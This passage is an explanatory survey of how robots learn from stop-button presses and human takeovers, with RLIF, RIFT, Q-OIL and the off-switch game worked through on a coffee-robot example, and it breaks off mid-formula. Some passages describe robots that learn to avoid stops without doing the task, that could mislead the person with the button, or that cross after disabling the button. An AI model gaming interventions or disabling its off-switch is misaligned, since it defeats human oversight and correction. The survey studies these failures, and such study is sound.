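Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used the same two options for a single action in the off-switch game. They note that the switch differs from a random failure, such as a lightning strike, because the press depends on how good the action is. Lightning would also stop the robot at the edge of the rug, but whether or not anyone cared about the rug.

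### One press at the edge of the rug

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the rug with a full cup, and today the person only half wants the coffee. Standing still is worth 0, and crossing the rug is worth 2 if the rug does not matter to her and −3 if it does. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the rug mattering to her, and β is 1.

If the rug matters, she presses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.953. If it does not, she presses by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119. After a press, the probability that the rug matters is

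(0.953 × 0.2) / (0.953 × 0.2 + 0.119 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67

If she does nothing, the same calculation with 0.047 and 0.881 gives about 0.01. Her silence is stronger evidence than a press, because it divides the odds that the rug matters by almost 19, while a press multiplies them by 8. The difference arises because a missed press would lose her 3 points and a needless one only 2, and in the model she is less likely to make the mistake that loses more points.

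In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) build a learning method on this kind of evidence. They argue that a person who chooses not to intervene shows that the robot's actions are good enough, and that most methods ignore this. But not pressing the button is only a choice if she was in a position to press it. The table shows how the example changes when she is less reliable, less attentive or clumsier.

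| The person | Chance of a press if the rug matters | Chance of a press if it does not | Rug matters, after a press | Rug matters, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, always watching | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.2, always watching | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| β = 1, watching half the time | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| β = 1, leans on the button by accident in one situation in ten | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

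Inattention makes silence less informative, because she may have been reading, but a press is as informative as before. If she watches half the time, she presses half as often whether or not the rug matters, so the ratio between the two chances stays the same. Accidents make a press less informative, because they add presses that have nothing to do with the rug. They leave silence as informative as before, because they remove the same share of silences whether or not the rug matters. Inattention and accidents together weaken a press more than accidents alone. If she watches half the time and has accidents as well, a press raises the probability only to 0.46, because a larger share of the presses are accidents.

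A designer cannot simply measure these rates once, because they depend on the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less reliable arm and were more prone to give the more reliable one corrections it did not need, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants made these corrections by hand, but there is no obvious reason why button presses would be different.

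The assumed β matters too. In simulations by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022), robots that overestimated β learned much worse rewards, while underestimating it did little harm. If the person makes no mistakes, a robot that assumes a low β still finds the true reward at least as likely as any other, but is less confident. If she does make a mistake, the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend guessing low when in doubt. A robot can also estimate β from people's feedback on a reward it already knows, but for stops by a simulated short-sighted person, this improved the learned reward only slightly.

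### What other kinds of feedback add

Formally, a press is a comparison between two trajectories. What the robot learns from the press depends on which trajectories are compared, as the table shows for the coffee robot.

| Feedback | What she chose from | What the robot can infer if she is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the edge of the rug | Stopping, or letting it cross | Crossing is worse than getting no coffee |
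| Comparison | Two routes to the armchair | The detour is better than the straight line |
| Physical correction | All the pushes she could have given | The detour is better than other nearby routes |
| Demonstration | All the trips she could have made | The detour is better than any other trip, including those that never reach the armchair |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the last three rows on a small grid with a rug. A comparison of two routes rules out half of the possible reward functions, those on which going on the rug is good. Neither a comparison nor a correction settles whether the goal is worth reaching, because both routes end there. A demonstration settles this as well as the question about the rug.

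A stop is imprecise in a different way, because it reveals only objections strong enough to outweigh the task. In the first example of the coffee robot, the straight line was worth 10 to someone who did not mind about the rug and 7 to someone who did. If a robot standing still with the coffee is worth 0, a person with only a stop button would press it less than once in a thousand trips, even if she minded. The robot would therefore learn almost nothing when she doesn't press. If it asked her to compare the two routes instead, she would usually choose the detour, which is worth 9 to her, over the straight line. When she does press, though, the robot learns that the stain is worse for her than going without coffee, whereas the comparison shows only that it is worse than an extra metre of travel.

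A physical correction also shows a direction. Robot arms have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their planned path afterwards. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated it as evidence instead. Their arm bends its planned path smoothly to fit the push, takes the result as the path the person wanted, and compares the features of the two paths:

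new weights = old weights + α × (features of her path − features of the robot's path)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the coffee robot gives each metre a weight of −1 and crossing the rug a weight of 0, and a push turns its two-metre route over the rug into a three-metre route around it. With α = 0.6, the weights become −0.4 per metre and −0.6 for crossing the rug. The detour now scores −1.2 and the straight route −1.4, so after one push the robot goes around. The push also reduced the weight on distance, which the person may not have intended. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that weighs many features will have to work out which of them the person was trying to correct.

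The researchers tested the method with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above the table, or over a laptop. People used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from them than when it returned to its old path, and the learning arm came closer to the desired behaviour. Participants felt it understood them better, but did not find it more predictable. The conditions were easy because the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the right path, and the arm already knew which two features to adjust.

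A demonstration can in principle reveal more than a comparison, but this advantage can disappear if the person is unreliable. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, it was best to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best order depends on β. At low β, when a person chooses almost at random, comparisons were more informative from the start, because a demonstration picked from thousands of possible trips will probably reveal little. They also tested stops, and no type of feedback was the most informative at every β.

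### Stopping when she could have corrected

When a person can either stop the robot or push it, her choice between the two is also evidence of what she wants. Suppose a third possibility is that she no longer wants coffee. In that case, crossing is worth −2 to her and the detour −3, because the robot is only in her way. If she does want coffee, the detour is worth 1 whether or not the rug matters. Suppose also that she presses stop and β is 1.

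| Candidate | Prior | After a stop, if she could only stop it | After a stop, if she could also push it around the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, rug does not matter | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Wants coffee, rug matters | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Does not want coffee | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

If a person can only correct a robot by pressing a stop button, the robot cannot tell whether she pressed it to protect a rug or because she changed her mind. If she could have pushed the robot around the rug but pressed the button instead, she has probably changed her mind.

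Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. First she chooses a type of feedback, with a probability that rises with the average reward she would get by using that type:

P(type | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward of using that type)

Then she chooses what to do within that type, which has its own β. A separate number, β₀, measures how reliably she picks the best type. For example, someone may know that a push is better than a stop and still push a heavy arm badly.

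In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a grid that contained lava, and a simulated person could switch it off or correct its path. In one layout, switching it off was best because every available correction led through lava. In the other layout, a correction was best. One version of the robot learned only from the feedback it received, while the other also took into account the type of feedback the person had chosen not to give.

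The second version ruled out more reward functions in both layouts. When the person switched it off, it assigned a higher probability to lava being bad. When she corrected it, her decision not to switch it off showed that reaching the goal was important. The second version also lost less reward in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀. At β₀ = 0, where the person picks the type of feedback at random, the two versions did equally well.

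The simulated person chose by the same formula that the robot used to interpret her, which is the best case for the method. A further test, over 50 random reward functions, varied the robot's assumed value of β₀, which measures how carefully the person chooses the type of feedback. If she chose it with even moderate care, a wrong value barely changed the robot's conclusions. But when she chose it at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its conclusions were badly wrong and it lost a lot of reward. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption of care for people who seem to choose the type carelessly.

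The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using demonstrations on grids with lava. Some errors did no harm on average. But in one example, the person had only bad routes and picked the least bad, while the robot believed she had turned down shorter routes with less lava. It concluded that she liked long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The coffee robot could make a similar mistake if the person is across the room with a remote control and cannot push it. If the robot thinks she can, it will wrongly use the last column of the table and decide that she does not want her coffee.

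### What she foresees, and what standing still costs

The formula for a press compares standing still with the trajectory the robot was going to execute. The person can make that comparison only if she knows what the robot is going to do. Ghosal and colleagues state this assumption openly. In their version she sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to end it:

P(stop at t | r) = exp(β·r(trajectory up to t)) / Σ exp(β·r(trajectory up to k))

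The sum runs over every moment k at which she could have stopped the robot, including the end. Suppose the coffee robot can stop at the door, at the edge of the rug, in the middle of it, or at the armchair. If the rug matters, stopping at these points is worth 0, 0, −5 and −3 respectively, since the damage is done once the robot is on the rug. If the rug doesn't matter, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 2. With β = 1 and a prior probability of 0.2 that the rug matters, a stop at the edge raises that probability to 0.56. A stop in the middle lowers it to less than 0.01, because someone who cared about the rug and saw the plan would have stopped the robot sooner.

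Using the formula with two options avoids that mistake, but then the late press gives no information about whether she cares about the rug. Both trajectories already include the stain, and finishing is 2 points better than stopping whether or not the rug matters, so the probability that it matters stays at 0.2. An onlooker who saw her lunge for the button as the first drops fell would still conclude that she cares about the rug.

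People often intervene late. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm, and many participants waited until the task was nearly over. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it moved towards the goal, predicted the timing better than one that used only noisy rationality. Removing noisy rationality from the larger model still made its predictions worse once the later corrections were included.

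Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when eight people took over from a simulated robot in three tasks. Just before a takeover, the robot's action was about as close to the best one available as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed in the preceding stretch. This was a small study of takeovers, but if people press stop for the same reason, a press may mean that the robot isn't making progress rather than that its next step is harmful.

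Often the person cannot see the robot's plan at all. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, she decides whether to press based on what she expects the robot to do. Suppose the coffee robot is about to turn aside, but she presses because she expects it to go straight. A robot that compares standing still with its real plan will infer that she objects to the detour. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore have the robot learn a separate estimate of what she expects. They also include the effort of intervening, so she steps in only if her own action would be better than the one she expects by more than that effort.

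Counting a halt as "standing still" also assumes that standing still does no harm. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, argue that this is often true because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit them, so most changes make things worse. They add that it is not always true, since a robot waiter should at least get out of the way if the electricity fails.

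If the coffee robot blocks the only door when it halts, and the person loses 2 points as a result, she will press the button less readily. The probability that the rug matters then rises to 0.91 if she presses and falls only to 0.06 if she doesn't. A robot that still gives halting a value of 0 will lower the probability to 0.01 when she doesn't press, because it mistakes her reluctance to have the door blocked for indifference to the rug. The numbers are the same if halting does no harm but the button is so far away that she loses 2 points by reaching it.

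## Can a machine learn a task from being stopped?

A robot can use a single stop to compare a few candidate reward functions, but when people have stopped it hundreds of times, researchers usually train it directly on the record of those stops. The robot learns to repeat what people let it do and to avoid what made them step in, often without any model of how people choose. This has worked for games, model cars and robot arms. But a robot can learn to avoid every stop without learning its task, and people often press the button too late for it to tell what they objected to.

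### Vetoes on single actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person oversee programs that were learning to play Atari games. The games ran slowly, and the overseer saw each action before it took effect. If the action would have caused a "catastrophe", the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the program lost points. The researchers defined catastrophes as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. After four and a half hours, they trained a classifier on the record of blocked and unblocked actions, and it did the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

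Without oversight, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Some deaths remained because the program could die in more varied ways and found situations that the classifier misjudged.

In another condition, the researchers kept the penalty but removed the blocking once the overseer had left. In Pong, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than the total points the program could win in a game, yet the program never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Once it learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalty, so it gradually forgot about it and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. This suggests that a machine may still need a person or another system to block its actions, even after it has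 learned from many stops.

The method took a lot of human time even for games, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that other Atari games would take years. They also chose only catastrophes that could be averted by changing the action at the last moment, so the overseer always objected to the current action and nobody had to work out which earlier action had caused the problem.

### Learning from being left alone

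Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), also use the times when the person does nothing as training data. They assume that she leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and steers it back. The robot learns a cost C(s, a) for doing action a in situation s, and each stretch of driving puts a condition on that cost:

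- While she leaves the robot alone, C(s, a) ≤ B, where B is a fixed threshold.
- In the last steps before she takes over, C(s, a) > B.
- While she is driving, her action costs less than any other action in the same situation.

The robot looks for a cost function that violates these conditions as little as possible, then always picks the action with the lowest cost. A simpler method called HG-DAgger uses only the last condition, so it copies what the person does during takeovers and ignores their timing. Spencer and colleagues compared the two on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to learn to take a sharp right turn without crashing. The table also includes a car that copied complete demonstrations. Jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changes.

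| What the car learned from | Steps driven by the person | All steps | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and their timing | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The car that copied demonstrations still collided after 1,680 steps. HG-DAgger needed the least data to avoid collisions, but its car weaved from side to side because most of its data showed a person swerving out of trouble. The car that also learned from timing needed about a minute of human driving, and its jerkiness was much closer to the person's, which was 0.0114. In simulation, how readily the supervisor intervened also mattered. A supervisor who took over at the slightest flaw kept the car from visiting the situations it had to learn about, and one who hardly ever took over taught it very little.

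Spencer and colleagues also prove that a robot can learn a near-optimal policy from an emergency stop alone. Here, "near-optimal" refers only to the conditions about being left alone and being interrupted. The theorem shows that the robot will rarely do anything a person would stop. Whether it also completes a task, such as fetching coffee, depends on what people stop it for.

### A robot that nobody needs to stop

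Suppose the person in the armchair presses the stop button whenever the coffee robot carries a full cup onto the rug, and at no other time. The robot loses 1 point for each press and gets nothing for anything else. If it takes the detour, waits at the door all day, or drives around the kitchen in circles, she never presses the button, so it scores 0 in each case. Under her own reward function, the detour is worth 9, waiting 0, and 50 metres of circling −50.

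Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how general this problem is. To find the average number of presses under a policy, take how often the policy does each thing in each situation, multiply by the chance that the person presses there, and add up the results. Anything she never presses for adds zero, however often the robot does it. So if some policy avoids presses altogether, the policies with the fewest presses are all those that keep away from two kinds of action: the ones she might press for, and the ones that lead somewhere a press is unavoidable, such as a corridor whose only exit is over the rug. In every other respect they can differ as much as they like. (The geometry in the title comes from treating these frequencies as coordinates. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat sides, and those with the fewest presses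 make up one side, edge or corner of it.)

How much a robot can learn from the presses depends on how different the remaining policies are. Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest gap in true reward between any two of them. If the person stopped the robot at every action except the best one, only one policy would remain and the gap would be zero. In the coffee example, the gap between the detour and the circling is at least 59 points. A stop button is badly suited to closing this gap, because someone who wants her coffee gains nothing by halting a robot that is already standing still.

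The clearest case in the experiments is Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The rule is sensible and a good pilot would never trigger it, but a program that learned only to avoid stops kept away from the ground altogether. In another test, the same method made a running figure called Half Cheetah bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

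These tests used RLIF, which Luo, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes it, RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so it does not need to assume that the person's corrections are good. Its reinforcement learning also includes a small bonus for varied behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this bonus is very small, RLIF ignores the task's reward when choosing among policies that are never stopped, and favours those with more varied behaviour. Its objective also does not distinguish between ways of avoiding a press, so misleading the person with the button would count as much as doing the job properly.

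### Staying close to an earlier policy

Robots that people supervise at work have usually had some training already, for example by copying demonstrations. Pronovost and colleagues use this earlier policy to choose among the policies that avoid stops. Their method, RIFT, maximises the expected total of

γᵗ × [−(chance of a stop) − ω × (distance from the earlier policy)]

Here γ is the discount factor and ω is a small positive weight. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the new policy often does things the earlier policy almost never did.

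For a single choice, the best new policy gives each option a probability proportional to its earlier probability times exp(−chance of a stop / ω). Suppose the coffee robot used to cross the rug on 70% of trips, take the detour on 25%, and get stuck waiting at the door on 5%. Now suppose the person always stops it on the rug.

| What the robot does | Earlier policy | Only avoiding stops | Avoiding stops and staying close |
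|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the rug | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes the detour | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Waits at the door | 5% | 50% | 17% |

The last column uses ω = 0.1. With this value the robot no longer crosses, and the 70% of trips on which it used to cross are divided among its other options in proportion to how often it chose them before. With ω = 1 the robot would still cross on 46% of trips, because changing its habits would be penalized almost as heavily as being stopped. In the experiments, performance stayed close to its best when ω varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

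Pronovost and colleagues prove that the new policy never leads to more stops than the earlier one, and leads to fewer unless the earlier policy already had as few as possible. RLIF has no such guarantee, because too large a bonus for variety can increase the number of stops. But RIFT's guarantee covers only stops. If the earlier policy had waited at the door on 25% of trips and taken the detour on 5%, the robot in the table would now mostly wait. They also prove that no rule for choosing among several stop-free policies can be right for every possible reward function. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about watching people, part of the answer has to come from outside the data. As a check, Pronovost's team built an earlier policy that had learned only from stops and succeeded nearly half the time. RIFT hardly changed its success rate, because the policy contained no information about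 the task beyond what the stops had already provided.

RIFT did much better than RLIF when a useful earlier policy was available. The table shows how often each succeeded when the supervisor stopped the robot late, failed to stop it when needed, or stopped it for no reason.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
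| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Makes no errors (separate runs) | 66% | 99% |
| Misses a due stop with 80% probability at each step | 31% | 99% |
| Misses a due stop with 99% probability at each step | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 80% of good runs needlessly | 47% | 92% |
| Stops about 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied between training runs, with margins of error of up to 27 points, so small differences within its column are weak evidence. Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they weaken the penalty without changing what it applies to. Needless stops are worse because they cut runs short, and a robot that is nearly always interrupted rarely reaches the end of the task.

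RIFT did more than copy the earlier policy, even though it stayed close to it. In one version of Lunar Lander, the supervisor was so strict that it would have stopped even an expert's normal landing. RIFT learned to bring the craft down more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy ever had, and it sometimes circled back for another attempt after a failed landing. When the supervisor monitored only sideways movement, some landings still ended in a crash, because the craft had never been stopped for falling too fast.

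Many learning programs treat a stop as the end of the run, so the robot loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. When Pronovost and colleagues trained the robot this way, it learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. The coffee robot that scored 0 for being stopped had the same problem. Pronovost and colleagues' solution is to count the penalty and then add the value of the next situation as if the run had continued, so the robot learns from the stop without treating it as the loss of all later reward.

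All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. Most of them stopped the robot when a single action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount, whereas the eight participants Teegavarapu and colleagues observed stepped in when progress stalled. This difference may matter in practice. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated robots, RLIF failed to learn the tasks in the time available. Pronovost and colleagues leave tests of RIFT with real people to future work, so its 99% figure applies to a well-defined kind of bad supervisor, and real supervisors may be bad in other ways.

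### Which action was she stopping?

Suppose the coffee robot chooses an action ten times a second, and the person needs 0.7 seconds to see a problem and press the button. If the press arrives at step 20, she was reacting to step 13. At half a metre per second, the robot has moved 35 centimetres in that time. It is now well onto the rug, although its mistake was failing to turn at the edge. If it attributes the press to the action it was taking at step 20, it will learn to keep off the middle of the rug but may keep driving over the edge.

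If her reaction always took 0.7 seconds, the robot could assign the penalty to the action seven steps before the press. But if it takes anything from 0.4 to 1.2 seconds, any of the nine actions from four to twelve steps back could be the cause. Reinforcement learning does pass a penalty backwards, but with a discount factor of 0.99, step 13 receives 93% of it and step 3, when the robot was still approaching the rug and had done nothing wrong, receives 84%. One press therefore hardly distinguishes between them. To tell them apart, the robot has to make other trips on which it does something different at step 13 and she doesn't press.

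Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They chose this number mainly because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for that long. The person's reaction time was much shorter than 15 steps.

A supervisor may take over late because they react slowly, are distracted, notice a small error only after it has grown, or wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a car that drifts off its path. If the expert takes over just before it hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees at the last moment, but not how to stay on its path. They measured the effect of delay by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated walking figure on takeovers by a simulated expert. With equally large sets of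 takeovers, the figure's average reward was 4,165 when the delay was low, 3,714 when it was average and 3,343 when it was high.

Their remedy asks the expert for one more piece of information. After each takeover, or once all the data is in, she rates how late it was:

1. The robot had made only a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, for example one that would have led to a crash within ten steps.
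3. It would have crashed or otherwise failed without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or she could no longer prevent it.

Zhu and colleagues treat the rating as how much accumulated error she tolerated before taking over. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover rated 3 must contain more than 3 units of error. A stretch that she let pass while tolerating only 2 must contain less than 2, so the first stretch was worse. If she let a stretch pass while tolerating 4, it could contain more or less error than the one rated 3, so the two can't be ranked. From many such pairs, the program learns how much error to assign to each action, using the same kind of formula that describes a noisily rational choice between two options. This doesn't require identifying the bad step in a stretch beforehand. The final policy is trained to copy the expert where she was driving and to keep the learned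 error low everywhere.

Human experts supervised three driving tasks in a simple simulator. The table shows how often the trained car left the road, drove on the wrong side or collided.

| Task | HG-DAgger | Timing, without delay ratings | Timing, with delay ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The middle column shows an adaptation of Spencer and colleagues' method. On the highway it failed every time and drove faster than the others, apparently because the supervisor reacted late and the method counted the driving before each reaction as approved. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad had also worked poorly, which suggests that many of those steps were harmless.

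Delay ratings help a lot on the highway, where the experts had taken over more than 2,200 times, but only a little at the intersection, where all the methods completed the task about half the time. The ratings have to be fairly good. During data collection, the researchers asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the car improved. When the researchers used these requested tolerances instead of the experts' ratings, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Because of these requests, some of the delay was deliberate, though Zhu and colleagues report that experts often reacted late without trying to. A person with an ordinary stop button provides no ratings, but a machine could ask for them afterwards.

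### What the moments before an intervention reveal

Delay makes it harder to tell which action was at fault, but what happens before an intervention can also be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. Participants could pause the arm at any moment and then show it a better path. The researchers recorded the arm's position every tenth of a second and turned each correction into two kinds of comparison.

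For the comparisons from after the pause, the researchers assumed that the person's path was better than the one the arm had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. For those from before the pause, they assumed that each moment until she intervened was worth less to her than the one before it. In another version, they assumed that the value first rose and then fell. They trained a small neural network on each set of comparisons to estimate how much a person would value any situation, given a possible goal. They then used the network to infer the person's goal and predict how soon she would intervene.

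The table gives the errors from the runs used to tune the models. The goal error measures how far the inferred probabilities are from the true goal, with 0 as a perfect match.

| What the model learned from | Error in the goal | Error in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path, compared as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path, compared point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Run-up, with value always falling | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
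| Run-up, with a peak and a drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point corrections were best for finding the goal, and the run-up with falling value was best for predicting the next intervention. A model that combined the two did well at both tasks, but in the final comparison it was not significantly better at finding the goal than either alone. Timing therefore adds little information about the goal when the robot already has the corrected path, and mainly helps predict when the person will step in.

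The result is more encouraging for a robot with only a stop button. Such a robot never receives a corrected path, but the run-up alone was enough to locate the goal fairly well. However, Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models on corrections whose true goal they knew, and participants who paused the arm knew they could then show it what they wanted. People who can only stop a robot may choose different moments to stop it. The researchers also did not use the learned values to control the arm, so the study does not show that the arm would have needed fewer corrections.

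The order of events before the pause mattered. When the researchers shuffled each model's values in time, five of the six models in the final comparison became worse at predicting the intervention. Together with the finding that people step in when progress stalls, this suggests that the question of which action the person was stopping may often have no exact answer. Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated supervisor reflects this, since it is likely to intervene when the robot's progress toward success over the last several steps is below a threshold. They ranked six learning methods by how well each did with this supervisor, and the ranking was identical to the one from real people. A simulated supervisor that reacts to single bad actions gave a ranking that matched less well.

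### Using takeovers without trusting them too much

A person who takes over shows the robot an alternative, which can supply some of the information a stop leaves out. Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE models both what the person expects from the robot and what she would do herself. According to Wang and Fitzgerald, her decisions about whether to intervene train both models, while her corrections train only the second. Wang and Fitzgerald's adaptation of MILE performed significantly worse than their combined model on both tasks, and it was less accurate at inferring the goals of people it had not seen in training. However, they had rebuilt MILE to learn values instead of policies, so this was not a test of the original method.

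Another way to deal with late reactions is to show the person what is about to happen. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a simulated car that displays where it will be over the next second if it continues with its current action. The supervisor takes over if the predicted path looks dangerous. The program then assumes that she would prefer her action to the car's both now and in the next few predicted situations, so one takeover teaches it about places the car has not yet reached.

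With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of which the person drove. The best competing method completed 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human driving. Cai and colleagues found that extending each takeover over four predicted steps worked best. When they extended it further, the supervisor's chosen action was too often wrong for the later situation. The method assumes that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best action.

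Teegavarapu and colleagues found that assumption false. In their data, people's corrections were worse than their deliberate demonstrations, and often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions the person took while in control, so it tries similar actions, and the bonus fades as people intervene less.

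An ordinary learning program would also learn to assign a high value to whatever leads to a bonus, so it would do things that make people take over, much as the coffee robot tilted its cup when a stop was worth 15 points. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus for the current action, while the other, which predicts everything that follows, counts only the task reward.

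On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. In one test, two robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. They succeeded in half of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the strongest alternative. In another test, the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts with Q-OIL and in three of ten with the strongest alternative. Unlike RLIF and RIFT, Q-OIL also receives a reward when the robot completes the task, so it does not have to infer the task from the interventions.

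## Why would a machine that is unsure of its goal leave its stop button working?

The robots in the last section learned from being stopped, but none of them could disable the button. Those that learned to avoid presses would have had a reason to disable it, because they would then avoid the penalties for being stopped. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that loses nothing by being stopped. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It expects her to press the button when stopping the robot is better for her than letting it continue.

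### The game

There is only one decision. The coffee robot stands at the edge of the rug with a full cup, and crossing is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act, which means crossing without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the button first.
- It can switch itself off.
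- It can wait, which means showing her that it intends to cross and leaving the decision to her. She then presses stop or lets it cross.

Both players receive the same payoff, since the robot's goal is her benefit.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she would press stop | Payoff if she would let it cross |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Setting the value of "off" to 0 does not affect the robot's choice, which depends only on the differences between payoffs. The table does assume that being off is worth the same whoever does the switching, and that asking does not reduce the payoff. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the robot needs the option of switching itself off. Without that option, a designer could make a robot leave its stop button working simply by giving it the goal of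 being off.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) add that the person knows what the action is worth but cannot tell the robot directly. If she could, the robot would not need to watch what she does with the button. Her knowledge may also be about facts rather than preferences. A robot that understood her preferences perfectly might still not know that the rug is borrowed, and the game treats both kinds of ignorance the same way.

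Let q(U) be the probability that she lets the robot cross when crossing is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[q(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, the robot crosses or switches itself off, whichever is better on average.

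### A person who always decides correctly

Suppose she lets the robot cross when U is zero or more and presses stop when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so waiting does at least as well as either for every value of U. It therefore also does at least as well on average, so Δ cannot be negative.

To find out when Δ is strictly positive, compare waiting with each alternative separately. Waiting and acting differ only if crossing is bad, in which case waiting avoids the loss. Waiting and switching off differ only if crossing is good, in which case waiting secures the gain. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

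Δ = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}

The first advantage is the chance that crossing is bad times the average loss, and the second is the chance that crossing is good times the average gain. If the robot gives each possibility some probability, both advantages are positive, so waiting is strictly better than anything else it can do.

For example, the robot estimates an 80% chance that nobody minds about the rug and crossing it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the rug is an heirloom and crossing it is worth −20.

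- Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So Δ is 4, and the robot would give up anything less than 4 points to keep the button working. The robot with a fixed reward in the first section would have cut the wire for any net gain. In Wängberg and colleagues' formulas, the result depends only on how likely the robot thinks the action is to be good, the action's average value when good and its average value when bad.

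The value of crossing may also vary continuously. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Acting yields 1. Waiting yields the average that remains after replacing every negative value with 0, which for a normal distribution is

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

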